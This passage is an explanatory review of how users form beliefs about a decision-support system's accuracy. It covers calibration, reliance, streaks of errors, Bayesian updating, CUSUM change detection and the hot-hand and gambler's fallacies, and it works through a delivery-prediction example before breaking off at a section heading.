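# Showing uncertainty and streaks in decision-support systems so that users judge accuracy correctly

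## What it means for a user's belief to match a system's accuracy

A decision-support system is software that gives a prediction or recommendation to a person who then makes the decision. Hospitals use these systems to select patients for further tests, and banks use them to identify suspicious payments. Whether the person follows the advice depends partly on how often she thinks the system is right. She bases that belief on what others tell her and on the successes and failures she sees. Either can mislead her, because a published figure may cover cases unlike hers and a short run of failures may be chance. Designers can try to correct the belief with a summary of past performance, a confidence figure beside each prediction, or a display that shows a recent run alongside the longer record.

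A dispatcher might use a tool that predicts whether a delivery will be late. Her firm has checked 200 of its predictions, and 160 were right. The tool then misses four in a row, and the dispatcher, who had thought it dependable, is now less sure. Its accuracy over all 204 predictions is 78.4%, only slightly below the 80% before the misses, but its accuracy over the last four is zero.

### Accuracy, perceived accuracy, trust and reliance

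Accuracy is the share of a stated set of cases on which the system is right, here 160 of 200, or 80%. The set has to be stated because a tool's accuracy can differ from one set to another. Suppose 150 of the checked deliveries were in the city, where the tool was right on 135 (90%), and the other 50 were rural, where it was right on 25 (50%). For a dispatcher who handles only rural routes, the tool is right half the time. Accuracy can also vary with what the system predicts. In an experiment in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), an AI judged from photographs whether people were over 21. It was right on about 76% of the photographs overall, 73% of those it labelled "over 21" and 80% of those it labelled "under 21".

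Perceived accuracy is the share of cases in which a user believes the system is right. If a delivery tool is right 80% of the time, a dispatcher who estimates its accuracy at 90% is 10 points too high. If four misses lower her estimate to 60%, she is 20 points too low.

Trust is a less precise idea than belief about accuracy. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, treats trust as an attitude towards a system and distinguishes it from reliance, which is behaviour that an observer can record. Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaire items. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju had people rate their agreement with "I trust the system" from 1 to 5, and asked separately how likely the AI was to be correct. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy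 and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) instead uses people's estimates of a system's accuracy as an indirect measure of their trust in it. This measure can miss distrust, because the dispatcher may estimate the tool's accuracy at exactly 80% and still distrust it, perhaps because its errors tend to fall on the most expensive deliveries.

Reliance means following the tool's advice, and it is easy to overcount. If the dispatcher and the tool both expect a parcel to be late, her decision doesn't show whether she relied on the tool. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from her own. If the dispatcher and the tool disagree on 60 of the 200 deliveries, and she chooses the tool's recommendation on 15 of those, her final decisions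 match the tool's on 155 deliveries. That is 77.5% of the total, which looks like heavy use, but her reliance is 15 out of 60, or 25%.

This same dispatcher may well believe that the tool is right 90% of the time and still have reason to overrule it, if she believes that she is right 95% of the time. By her figures, and if her errors are unrelated to the tool's, the tool would be right in only about a third of their disagreements. A colleague who believes that the tool is right 65% of the time, which is 15 points too low, but that he is right only 55% of the time, has reason to follow it whenever they disagree. The dispatcher therefore relies on the tool less than her colleague does, even though she overestimates its accuracy and he underestimates it.

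Measured trust and reliance are only weakly related in practice too. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, asked 298 people to predict which university students would drop out, with advice from a simulated AI that was right on 11 of 15 cases. Self-reported trust correlated with the rate of agreement with the AI at only r = 0.25, so one accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. Participants agreed with the AI 73% of the time overall, but those who had to record their own answer first changed it in only 35% of the cases where the AI then disagreed.

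### The right overall figure, and knowing which cases are doubtful

A user can have the right overall figure and still be badly informed. Suppose a tool is right on 90% of city deliveries, 50% of rural deliveries and 80% of deliveries overall. A dispatcher who gives it an 80% chance of being right on every delivery has the overall figure exactly right, but she is 10 points too low on city routes and 30 points too high on rural ones, where her error does more harm. A colleague who expects 80% accuracy on city routes and 40% on rural ones averages 70%, which is 10 points too low overall. But he knows where to double-check, and for many purposes his beliefs are better.

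*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured both calibration and discrimination. Participants read a language model's answer to a question, along with its explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The study compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which participants could not see. It defines the calibration gap as the difference in how well the two sets of probabilities fit the results, and the discrimination gap as the difference in how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. It measured discrimination with AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The dispatcher who says 80% every time scores 0.5, because ties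 count as half, and her colleague scores about 0.73.

The 122 people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60, while the models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which have long since been replaced, so the exact figures are out of date. The result still shows that the models contained information about which answers were doubtful, and that this information mostly did not reach the reader.

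Even a perfectly communicated confidence score may be poor at picking out errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) distinguishes knowing the average error rate from knowing which particular answers are errors. In its simulation, with an AUC of 0.71, cutting a language model's error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers meant discarding 52% of the correct ones.

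The two kinds of knowledge also call for different remedies. Guo and colleagues point out that a user who misjudges how often the AI is right may simply lack information, which a figure for its accuracy on fresh cases could supply. A user who judges this correctly but still follows the AI in the wrong cases may need a better display or more reason to pay attention. Their framework divides the resulting loss into a part from relying on the AI too much or too little and a part, called discrimination loss, from relying on it in the wrong cases. The 60 disagreements can illustrate discrimination loss alone if 30 are in the city, where the tool is right in 25, and 30 are rural, where the dispatcher is right in 25. If she follows the tool only in the city, she gets 50 of the 60 right. If she follows it in a random half of the cases, she relies on it just as much but can expect to get only 30 right.

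### What "calibrated" describes

People apply the word "calibrated" to models, to published figures and to users, and it does not mean quite the same each time.

A model's confidence is calibrated when it matches results, so that about 70% of the predictions given 70% confidence turn out right. This is a weak requirement. If the delivery tool printed "80%" beside every forecast, its confidence would be perfectly calibrated on the 200 checked cases, but the dispatcher couldn't use it to tell which deliveries to worry about.

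A performance summary gives one accuracy figure for many cases, so it matches the system's accuracy only if that figure equals how often the system is right on the cases the reader will meet. A tool that was right on 160 of 200 checked deliveries was 80% accurate on those deliveries. If next month's deliveries are half city and half rural, the tool will be right about 70% of the time at its present rates for each, and a reader who expects 80% will be too optimistic. A useful summary therefore specifies the cases and the period it covers.

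A user is usually called "calibrated" when her perceived accuracy matches the system's accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues use a stricter sense, in which the probabilities she gives to individual predictions match how often those predictions are correct. Measuring this for one person takes many judgements. Each participant judged 40 answers, which was too few, so the researchers calculated calibration error for whole groups.

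A group's average belief can also match a system's accuracy when individual beliefs do not. If a system is right 80% of the time, and half the dispatchers in a firm believe it is right 60% of the time and half believe 100%, their average is correct but each of them is off by 20 points. In the age-guessing experiment, Kovach and colleagues told one group of participants that the AI was right about 76% of the time and told the other group nothing. At the end, the informed group put its accuracy at 68.2% on average and the uninformed group at 67.0%, a difference that chance could easily produce. But the typical distance between a person's belief and the truth was 13.8 points in the informed group and 18.4 in the other. The averages hid this difference because overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled out.

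### Finding out what a user believes

The simplest method is to ask users for a percentage, which a researcher can compare directly with the system's accuracy, but their answers can depend heavily on the wording. Kovach and colleagues asked how often the AI's prediction had matched the truth, while Biswas and colleagues asked how likely the AI was to be right on the next trial. These questions are equivalent for a user who thinks of each prediction as a separate draw from the same long record. But after four misses, a user who believes in streaks might sincerely answer 80% to the first question and 50% to the second.

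A user's stated percentage also doesn't show how firmly she holds that belief. Biswas and colleagues examined this by asking people what they would believe if the AI's next answer were correct, and what they would believe if it were wrong. Someone whose 80% estimate has the weight of 10 remembered cases should drop to about 73% after one wrong answer, while someone whose estimate has the weight of 200 should drop only to 79.6%. A user's belief may also change while her stated percentage stays the same. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), which builds on Biswas and colleagues' task, includes a model in which people change their stated belief only when the evidence calls for a large enough change. If people do behave this way, a slider will miss small shifts until they add up.

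Economists often attach money to questions about beliefs to reward careful answers. Kovach and colleagues did this for their participants' beliefs about the photographs, though not for the question about the AI's accuracy. They used a binarized scoring rule, which turns the error in a stated probability into a chance of winning a fixed prize. In the standard version, applied to the delivery tool, the dispatcher states a probability p that the next prediction will be right. She wins the prize with probability 1 − (1 − p)² if the prediction is right and 1 − p² if it is wrong. When her real belief is 80%, an honest answer gives her an 84% chance of the prize and an answer of 90% gives her 83%. An honest answer always gives her the best chance, because misstating her belief by some amount lowers the chance of winning by the square of that amount.

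Squaring the error also means that small errors carry little penalty. With the $6 prize in that experiment, being 10 points off costs a participant 6 cents on average, and only if the computer draws that answer for payment. Kovach and colleagues also cite evidence that explaining the rule in detail can make reports less truthful. They told participants only that honest answers would maximise their chance of the bonus, so the method relied on participants believing them.

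The third method is to have people make a decision. In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) showed people short records of successes and failures and asked whether they would "count on" the next outcome being a success. One decision, drawn at random, paid £0.75 if it was correct. The question is easy to understand, and the answer affects what people are paid. But it shows only which side of 50% a belief is on. A dispatcher whose belief falls from 90% to 60% after the four misses says yes both times. If the true chance is 80%, a dispatcher who believes it is 55% gives the same answers as one who believes it is 80%. Over many people and many records, the share of yeses shows which way beliefs lean, but not how far any of them is from the truth.

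Biswas and colleagues also recorded whether users chose to do the task themselves or hand it to the AI. This choice measures reliance, which differs from belief about the system because it also depends on the user's opinion of her own ability.

### Where the design proposal comes from

In the conclusion of their December 2025 paper, Herold and colleagues propose using three kinds of display together: clear communication of uncertainty, calibrated performance summaries and interfaces that put streaks in context. They write that these "may help align user beliefs with actual model performance". They add that regulators and platform designers might encourage standard reporting of accuracy and calibration.

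Herold and colleagues compared how people react to the same record when they think it comes from an AI, a human forecaster or dice. Their experiment gives only a reason to expect that short records will sway users. They deliberately did not assess whether participants' inferences were correct, so they did not measure the error that the displays would have to reduce. They also did not show any participant a confidence figure, a summary of long-run accuracy, or a streak set against a longer record.

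## What a streak reveals about accuracy

The dispatcher's tool had been right on 160 of 200 checked deliveries when it missed four in a row. If she knew that its accuracy was exactly 80% and would stay there, and that one result had no bearing on the next, the four misses should not change her expectations. But she can't be sure of the exact figure from 200 cases, and the accuracy may have changed since. An ideal observer, who applies the rules of probability to everything she knows, would revise her belief by an amount that depends on how uncertain the figure is and how likely it is to have changed. Rao and Hastie (2023) made a similar distinction in the experiments for *Predicting Outcomes in a Sequence of Binary Events*, varying whether people knew the underlying rate. Real users often depart from the ideal. Biswas and colleagues, for instance, found that people revised their beliefs about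 an AI at roughly half the rate that probability theory prescribes.

### How often chance alone produces a run

A tool that is right 80% of the time will miss four particular deliveries in a row with probability 0.2⁴ = 0.0016, or 1 in 625. This figure overstates how unusual the dispatcher's four misses are, because she didn't pick those deliveries in advance. She would have noticed four misses in a row anywhere in her record, and such a streak is much more likely to occur somewhere in the record than on four particular deliveries.

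*Long Run Predictions* (Schilling, 1994) gives a simple way to estimate how many runs of errors chance should produce. A run of errors can only begin just after a correct prediction, unless it begins with the first case. In 100 cases, an 80% accurate tool makes about 80 correct predictions, and an error follows about 16 of them. A second error follows about one in five of those errors, which gives an expected 3.2 runs of two or more errors and, by the same reasoning, 0.64 runs of three or more.

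The 0.64 is an average number of runs. The probability of seeing at least one is lower, because some records contain several. Malinovsky (2020), in *A note on the closed-form solution for the longest head run problem*, sets out an exact method, which Uspensky published in 1937 for a problem that Abraham de Moivre had solved two centuries earlier. Let y(n) be the probability that n cases contain a run of at least three errors. The first such run ends exactly at case n + 1 only if that case and the two before it are errors, the case before those is a success, and no run of three has occurred earlier. So

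y(n + 1) = y(n) + [1 − y(n − 3)] × 0.8 × 0.2³

with y(0), y(1) and y(2) equal to zero and y(3) equal to 0.008. The probability is 0.0144 after four cases, and repeating the step up to case 100 gives 0.47. Nearly half of all 100-case records from this tool will therefore contain a run of three or more errors, even though nothing is wrong with it.

The same method gives a 12% chance of four or more errors in a row somewhere in 100 cases, and 22% in 200. If a firm has 50 dispatchers and each checks 100 predictions, about six of them should see such a run. Schilling makes this point with a roulette wheel at Monte Carlo that landed on black 26 times in a row in 1913. The odds against that in any 26 spins chosen beforehand were about 68 million to one, but he estimates that fair wheels have made half a billion spins, among which the longest run of one colour should be about 27.

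When a tool is usually right, its runs of correct predictions are much longer than its runs of errors. For outcomes with probability p, Schilling's formula gives the typical longest run in n cases as the logarithm of n(1 − p) to the base 1/p. With p = 0.8 and n = 100, that is about 13, so a dozen correct predictions in a row are no sign that an 80% tool has improved.

Streaks carry some information about accuracy. A tool that is right 90% of the time has about an 8% chance of making three or more errors in a row somewhere in 100 cases, while a tool that is right 70% of the time has an 86% chance. But anyone who has all 100 results can count the errors, and if accuracy is fixed and the cases are independent, the order of the results adds no further information about accuracy.

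### How far four misses should move an estimate

The usual way to update an estimate from such a count is the beta-binomial model. It treats accuracy as a fixed but unknown number θ and describes the observer's belief about θ with a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1 − θ)^(b−1). The numbers a and b work like a remembered record of a successes and b failures. By Bayes' rule, each new success multiplies the density by θ and each new failure multiplies it by 1 − θ. After s successes and f failures, then, the belief is again a beta distribution, with a + s in place of a and b + f in place of b. The observer should expect the next prediction to be right with probability

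(a + s) / (a + b + s + f).

Suppose a new dispatcher's belief about the system's accuracy carries the weight of ten cases, eight right and two wrong. After four misses, her estimate should fall from 80% to 8/14, or 57%. If a colleague gives full weight to the 200-case record, the colleague's estimate should fall only to 160/204, or 78%. Both responses are correct, and they differ because the new dispatcher was much less certain before the misses. The standard deviation of her belief was 12 percentage points, while her colleague's was 3.

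If the tool gets the next 16 deliveries right, the new dispatcher's estimate should rise to 24/30, which is 80% again. She would have reached the same figure if the four misses had been scattered among the 16 successes, because the formula uses only the counts.

An old record should count for more the more closely its cases resemble the new ones. If all four misses were on rural routes, they belong with the rural record of 25 right out of 50, and the estimated accuracy for those routes falls from 50% to 46% (25/54).

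### When accuracy may have changed

The beta-binomial model gives the oldest case as much weight as the newest, which is right only if accuracy has stayed the same. If the vendor replaced the prediction model last week, the 160 successes came from a tool the firm no longer uses.

After four misses in a row, an observer can compare two hypotheses: the tool is still right 80% of the time, or its accuracy dropped to 50% just before the misses. An error has probability 0.5 if accuracy has dropped and 0.2 if it hasn't, so each error multiplies the odds of a drop by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and four errors multiply them by 2.5⁴, or about 39. Each success multiplies the odds by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625.

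The conclusion depends heavily on how likely the dispatcher thought a drop was beforehand. If she gave it a probability of 1%, the odds were 1 to 99, and multiplying by 39 brings them to about 0.39 to 1, or 28%. If she gave it 10%, the odds were 1 to 9 and become about 4.3 to 1, or 81%. She should now expect the next prediction to be right with probability 72% in the first case and 56% in the second. Both figures are well below the 78% she got from the 200-case record when she ruled out a change, because that record is a weaker guide if accuracy may have dropped.

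Later successes should move her back toward her earlier belief, but more slowly, since it takes about two successes to cancel one error. The size of the suspected drop also matters. If accuracy might have fallen only to 70%, each error multiplies the odds of a drop by 1.5, so four errors raise a 1% probability to 5% and a 10% probability to 36%. A short run can therefore reveal a large drop in accuracy but provides little evidence about a modest one.

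The starting probability has to come from outside the run. A dispatcher who knows that the vendor has just updated the model has good reason to start nearer 10% than 1%, since an update can make a model worse on some cases even if it improves the average. New kinds of cases are also a reason to start higher. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices that use AI, and its *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* lists equipment, protocols and patient populations among the things that change over time and between clinical sites. It adds that a model can give unexpected outputs on data unlike its development data. For the delivery tool, a similar change might be a new depot or the first winter in use.

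### Hard cases that arrive together

All of these calculations assume that, for a given accuracy, each result is independent of the others. Deliveries don't meet this assumption, because a morning's list may be mostly rural and a snowstorm affects every van at once.

Suppose deliveries keep the mix in the checked record, with three quarters in the city (90% right) and one quarter rural (50% right). If the two kinds arrive thoroughly mixed, the chance that it misses a given four in a row is still 0.0016. If they arrive in batches, so that any four consecutive deliveries are of the same kind, the chance is

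0.25 × 0.5⁴ + 0.75 × 0.1⁴ = 0.0157,

which is about ten times higher, although accuracy over the whole set of deliveries is the same. Runs of four errors are then much more common than the independent model predicts. They are also informative about what comes next. Four misses make it almost certain that the batch is rural, so the tool's chance of being right on the next delivery in that batch is about 50%. A dispatcher who expects the bad spell to continue is correct, for as long as the batch lasts.

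A user can't tell from a record of right and wrong answers alone whether a streak of errors came from a batch of rural deliveries or a general drop in the tool's accuracy. Four errors in a row are 39 times as likely at 50% accuracy as at 80%, whatever lowered the accuracy. To separate the two explanations, the user has to check whether the cases were rural and whether the tool still gets city deliveries right.

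Errors can also share a single cause. If all four parcels were bound for the same street, and the tool had no record that the street was closed, the four errors would be closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Counting them as one error would raise the estimated probability of a general drop in accuracy from 1% to about 2.5%, not 28%. Mathematicians have extended the theory of runs to cases like these. *Longest run for q-binary trials* (2026) cites work on trials that depend on one another, and derives exact results for a case in which the chance of success varies from trial to trial by a geometric rule. Using such results requires knowing how the cases depend on one another or how the chance of success varies.

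### Accuracy after a success, in short records

Someone who suspects that a tool's successes or failures come in clusters might check the record for how often the tool is right just after it has been right. Miller and Sanjurjo's *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?* (2018) showed that this check gives a biased answer in short records.

Their simplest example is a fair coin flipped three times. The observer writes down each flip that immediately follows a head and works out the share of heads among them. Of the eight equally likely sequences, TTT and TTH contain no flip after a head. The other six are:

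| Sequence | Flips that follow a head | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|
| THT | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

The average of the six shares is 2.5/6, or 5/12, even though a fair coin lands heads half the time after a head. Of the eight recorded flips in the six sequences, four are heads. The bias comes from averaging by sequence. HHH contributes two heads and HTT contributes one tail, but both sequences count equally. Heads that follow heads tend to occur in the same few sequences, so each of them gets less weight.

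Miller and Sanjurjo prove that the bias exists for any chance of success between 0 and 1, and for runs of any length that leaves at least two later trials in the record. By their formula, if a tool has an 80% chance of being right on every case, its accuracy after a success will average about 78% in ten-case records and 75% in five-case records. The bias is larger when accuracy after a success is compared with accuracy after a failure. In records of n cases where both figures exist, accuracy after a success is lower by 1/(n − 1) on average, whatever the tool's accuracy, which is 11 percentage points with ten cases.

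The bias is larger after longer runs and can persist in long records. Miller and Sanjurjo calculate that, for an outcome with a 25% probability, the share of trials with that outcome immediately after three in a row averages only 16% across sequences of 100 trials. If the outcome is an error by a tool that is right 75% of the time, the tool will appear, on average, to be 84% accurate just after three misses. A display that reported "accuracy after a success" or "accuracy after three misses" from each user's own short record would have the same bias, and would make it look as if runs tend to reverse when they don't.

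The mistake affected research on the hot-hand belief, the expectation that a run will continue. In 1985 Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky concluded that basketball players shoot no better after a run of hits than after a run of misses. Schilling, drawing on related work, suggested that momentum in sport might be an illusion. Miller and Sanjurjo later reanalysed the 1985 shooting data. When they pooled all players' shots, the success rate was 17 percentage points higher after three hits than after three misses. The difference was 14 points after they allowed for differences between players and corrected the bias. So the hot-hand belief isn't always a fallacy, and whether it is one depends on the process that produces the outcomes.

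If a designer pools the cases from many records, so that each case counts equally, the bias shrinks towards zero as records accumulate. But pooling records from tools of different accuracy creates the opposite bias. The more accurate tools have more successes, so they contribute more of the cases that follow a success. This raises the apparent accuracy after a success even if no tool is streaky. Miller and Sanjurjo note that collecting cases until a fixed number have followed a run, instead of stopping at a fixed total, removes the original bias entirely.

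### Testing for a change as results arrive

The odds calculation assumed that any drop in accuracy came just before the four misses. In practice, nobody knows when a drop will come, and someone who keeps checking will eventually see a suspicious run of misses by chance. A monitoring rule must limit these false alarms.

*Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of monitoring methods, defines degradation as performance more than a set margin below its level in validation, the testing done before use. A tool that was 80% accurate in validation and hasn't changed will still fail about 9% of checks by chance if the margin is 10 points and each check covers 20 cases. With 100 cases per check, it will fail less than 1% of the time, but the user may have to wait 100 cases to find out about a real drop. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based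 Digital Health* (2025) argues for formal hypothesis tests, which take this chance variation into account.

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, doesn't use a fixed window. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, describe it as a running total of evidence. Each case multiplies the odds of a change by some factor, and the monitor adds the logarithm of that factor to the total. For a drop in accuracy from 80% to 50%, it adds ln 2.5 = 0.92 for an error and subtracts 0.47 for a success. The monitor resets the total to zero whenever it falls below zero, and raises an alarm when it reaches a chosen threshold.

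Since 0.92 is nearly twice 0.47, a person could keep score by hand, adding 2 points for an error and subtracting 1 for a success. Resetting to zero is essential because it prevents a good history from masking a recent decline. Without the reset, the 160 successes and 40 errors on record would leave the score at −80. If accuracy then dropped to 50%, the score would rise by only half a point per case on average, so it would take about 160 cases to return to zero.

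The threshold sets the balance between false alarms and delay. The table shows the average number of cases before an alarm, calculated using these rounded points and a starting score of zero, alongside the averages for a cruder rule that raises an alarm after four misses in a row.

| Rule | Cases before a false alarm, accuracy still 80% | Cases to detect a drop to 50% | Cases to detect a drop to 70% |
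|---|---|---|---|
| Four misses in a row | 780 | 30 | 175 |
| CUSUM, alarm at 8 points | 254 | 14 | 55 |
| CUSUM, alarm at 11 points | 1,051 | 20 | 111 |
| CUSUM, alarm at 14 points | 4,080 | 26 | 198 |

The dispatcher's four misses raise the score from zero to 8, which would set off only the most sensitive of the three CUSUM rules. The rule with an alarm at 11 beats the four-in-a-row rule in every column because it also detects clusters of errors with an occasional success between them.

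Raising the alarm threshold from 8 to 14 points makes false alarms 16 times rarer and adds only 12 cases of delay when accuracy drops to 50%. Xie and colleagues give the general result that, when false alarms are rare, the delay is roughly the logarithm of the average time between them, divided by the average evidence each case provides after the change. For a drop to 50%, that evidence is 0.22 per case, so making false alarms ten times rarer adds about ten cases of delay. For a drop to 70%, it is only 0.028, and the same reduction in false alarms would add about 80 cases even with a CUSUM tuned to that smaller drop, so users can't expect any display to reveal a small decline quickly.

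*Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) also guarantees that, with the exact logarithms, the average time to a false alarm is at least e raised to the power of the threshold. A threshold of 6.9 therefore ensures an average of at least about 1,000 cases before a false alarm. Prathapan, a researcher at the FDA, has presented a CUSUM tool for medical AI based on the same trade-off. It sets the test's parameters from an acceptable false-alarm rate and estimates how long it will take to detect a decline of a given size.

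Xie and colleagues report that a slightly modified CUSUM detects a change with the shortest possible worst-case average delay for a given rate of false alarms. The proof assumes that cases are independent and that the accuracies before and after the change are known. A batch of rural deliveries would raise the score just as a real drop in accuracy does, unless the monitor uses the accuracy expected for each kind of delivery. With that adjustment, a miss on a hard case adds less to the score than a miss on an easy one.

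Shiryaev's Bayesian version of the test gives the probability that a change has already happened. Before each new result, it adds a small chance that accuracy has just dropped, then updates the odds as before. If that chance is 1 in 1,000 per case and the dispatcher starts out certain that nothing has changed, the four misses raise the probability of a drop to about 6%. This probability is easier to explain to users than a CUSUM score, but someone has to estimate how often the tool's accuracy is likely to change.

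## How people read a record of successes and failures

After the tool misses four deliveries in a row, one dispatcher may expect a fifth miss because she thinks the tool has stopped working, while her colleague may expect a success because he thinks one is due. Her expectation is the hot-hand belief applied to failures instead of successes. His is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of independent outcomes is due to reverse. Economists have traced these seemingly opposite expectations to the same misunderstanding of chance.

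People can exaggerate a hot hand even when it is real. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, gives the example of a basketball player who makes 45% of his three-point shots, and 50% after making two in a row, while people believe he makes 60% after two in a row.

### The law of small numbers

In 1971 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a belief in the "law of small numbers", the idea that even a small sample will closely resemble the population it comes from. *Inference by Believers in the Law of Small Numbers* (Rabin, 2000) reviews evidence that people hold this belief. In one study, Kahneman and Tversky asked students which of two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and the other with about 15, had more days in a year on which over 60% of the babies were boys. The share of boys varies more in small samples, so the smaller hospital should have about 55 such days a year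 and the larger one about 25. Only 22% of the students chose the smaller hospital, and 56% thought the numbers would be about the same.

People also underestimate how closely large samples tend to match the true rate. In another study, participants gave, on average, a more than 1 in 10 chance that over 750 of 1,000 newborns would be boys, though this is practically impossible. As a result, Rabin notes, people often infer too much from a percentage based on a few cases and too little from one based on very many. A dispatcher who makes this mistake will give "80% accurate" much the same weight whether her firm checked 20 deliveries or 2,000.

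In a sequence, the same belief leads people to expect successes and failures to balance out quickly. When Rapoport and Budescu asked people to make up random sequences of 150 outcomes, they switched outcomes about 58% of the time. Four outcomes in a row were the same only about 4% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a fair coin. Rabin and Vayanos (2010), in *The Gambler's and Hot-Hand Fallacies*, estimate from these sequences that people put the chance of heads after three heads in a row at 30%.

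Gold and Hester (1987) tested the belief that a run of one outcome makes the other due, with course credit at stake. Students heard that a coin with a red side and a black side had landed red four times in a row. They could take 70 points for certain or gamble on winning 100 with the next flip. When red was the winning colour, 24 of 29 students took the certain points, but when black was the winning colour, only 8 of 30 did. Among other students, who waited 24 minutes before the same flip, 18 of 32 took the certain points when red was the winning colour and 13 of 29 did when black was. The wait weakened the belief that black was due, although waiting can't change a coin's odds.

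### How the gambler's fallacy can lead to a hot-hand belief

In Rabin's model, a person reasons as if each result were a ball drawn from a small urn and not put back. Suppose she is certain that a financial analyst succeeds in half of all years, and she imagines an urn with two success balls and two failure balls. After one success, the urn holds one success ball and two failure balls, so she puts the chance of another success at 1/3, when it is still 1/2.

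The same mistake can make someone expect a run to continue if she doesn't know how good the analyst is. Rabin supposes that an analyst is equally likely to be bad, average or good. The table shows each type's true chance of succeeding two years in a row, and the chance according to someone who imagines a four-ball urn.

| Type of analyst | Success rate | True chance of two successes | Chance in the urn model |
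|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/4 × 0 = 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 |
| Good | 3/4 | 9/16 | 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2 |

She underestimates the chance of two successes for every type of analyst, but by the smallest proportion for a good one. So after seeing two successes, she thinks the analyst is 75% likely to be good, when the correct probability is 64%.

Her forecasts first fall and then rise as the run of successes grows. At the start she correctly gives the analyst a 50% chance of success. After one success she lowers it to 44%, when she should raise it to 58%. After two she raises it to 69%, when it should be 64%. Exactly when her forecasts start to rise depends on Rabin's assumption that the urn refills after every two draws, which he calls highly artificial and uses to simplify the mathematics.

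Rabin also shows that she will see differences in skill that don't exist. If she looks at two years of results from many analysts who are all average, she will conclude that some are good and some are bad. He offers this as a reason people pay for financial expertise that is entirely illusory.

A longer case-by-case record does not always help people judge accuracy. A good analyst will sometimes fail two years in a row. Someone with an extreme belief in the law of small numbers thinks this is almost impossible for a good analyst, so she eventually decides that he is average, even though he has succeeded in three quarters of all years. In this model, she would have reached the right answer after enough cases if she had seen only the totals. Noor and Payró (2026), in *Belief in Mean Reversion and the Law of Small Numbers*, instead describe the mistake as a belief that a coin's bias corrects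 itself. In their model, the person never rules out the true rate.

Rabin and Vayanos extend the theory to skill that may change over time. They treat each result as the sum of skill and luck, and suppose that the person wrongly expects luck to reverse. If e(t) is the luck in period t, she expects it to be

−α × [e(t − 1) + δe(t − 2) + δ²e(t − 3) + …]

where α is the strength of the fallacy and δ is the weight that each older result keeps relative to the one after it. Rabin and Vayanos find that α = 0.2 and δ = 0.7 roughly fit the made-up coin sequences. If heads counts as +1 and tails as −1, three heads in a row give an expected value of −0.2 × (1 + 0.7 + 0.49) = −0.44. This corresponds to a 28% chance of heads, close to the 30% in the data.

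Someone who expects luck to reverse will see more long runs than she thinks luck can produce, and she may explain them by a change in skill. An investor who sees a mutual fund do well several times in a row might decide that it has hired better managers. After a short run, she mainly expects the fund's luck to turn. As the run continues, her belief in the new managers grows until it outweighs that expectation, and she predicts more good results. With the values Rabin and Vayanos use for illustration, this happens at about the third good result.

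The investor makes this mistake only if she thinks that skill can change and stay changed for a while. Someone who knows that a coin is fair has no reason to think its odds have changed, so she keeps expecting reversals. Rabin and Vayanos therefore expect the hot-hand fallacy mainly where human skill is involved, because a player's performance plausibly varies with mood and wellbeing. Users may find change just as plausible in software that the vendor keeps updating.

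### Skill, intention and chance

Herold and colleagues cite three psychological studies suggesting that people's expectations about a run depend on what they think produced it. Ayton and Fischer (2004) argued that people expect runs to continue when they attribute the outcomes to human skill, and to reverse when they attribute them to an inanimate chance process. Burns and Corpus (2004) found that people's expectations depended on whether they thought the process was random. Caruso, Waytz and Epley (2010) found that the more intentional and goal-directed a process seemed, the more people expected its runs to continue. Gamblers can hold both expectations at once. Croson and Sundali (2005) found that casino players avoided betting on a colour that had come up often, but raised their bets after winning.

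Rao and Hastie noted that people usually know the odds of a coin or a roulette wheel, but not the success rate of a car salesman or a basketball player. When the rate is unknown, a run of successes is evidence that it is high, so it is reasonable to expect more. Earlier experiments that compared chance with skill may therefore also have compared known rates with unknown ones.

In six experiments, Rao and Hastie varied the two separately. Participants saw records of eight outcomes from a random device, a person pursuing a goal or a financial market. Some knew the exact rate at which the source produced each outcome, some knew only that it was one of three equally likely rates, and some knew nothing about it. Six of the 18 records ended in runs of two to seven identical outcomes.

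The longer the run, the more strongly people generally expected it to continue. They tended to expect a reversal only when the source was a random device with a known rate of 50%. Uncertainty about the rate therefore seems to explain much of the hot-hand pattern. But the type of source also mattered, because people did not show the same bias towards reversal when they knew that a person or a market had a 50% rate.

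Rao and Hastie interpret the growing expectation of repetition as simple updating, in which people raise their estimate of the rate as they see more outcomes of one kind. In a record of eight outcomes, a long run also means many outcomes of one kind, so a researcher testing whether the run itself matters has to keep the number of each kind fixed and change only the order.

### The same records attributed to an AI, a person or dice

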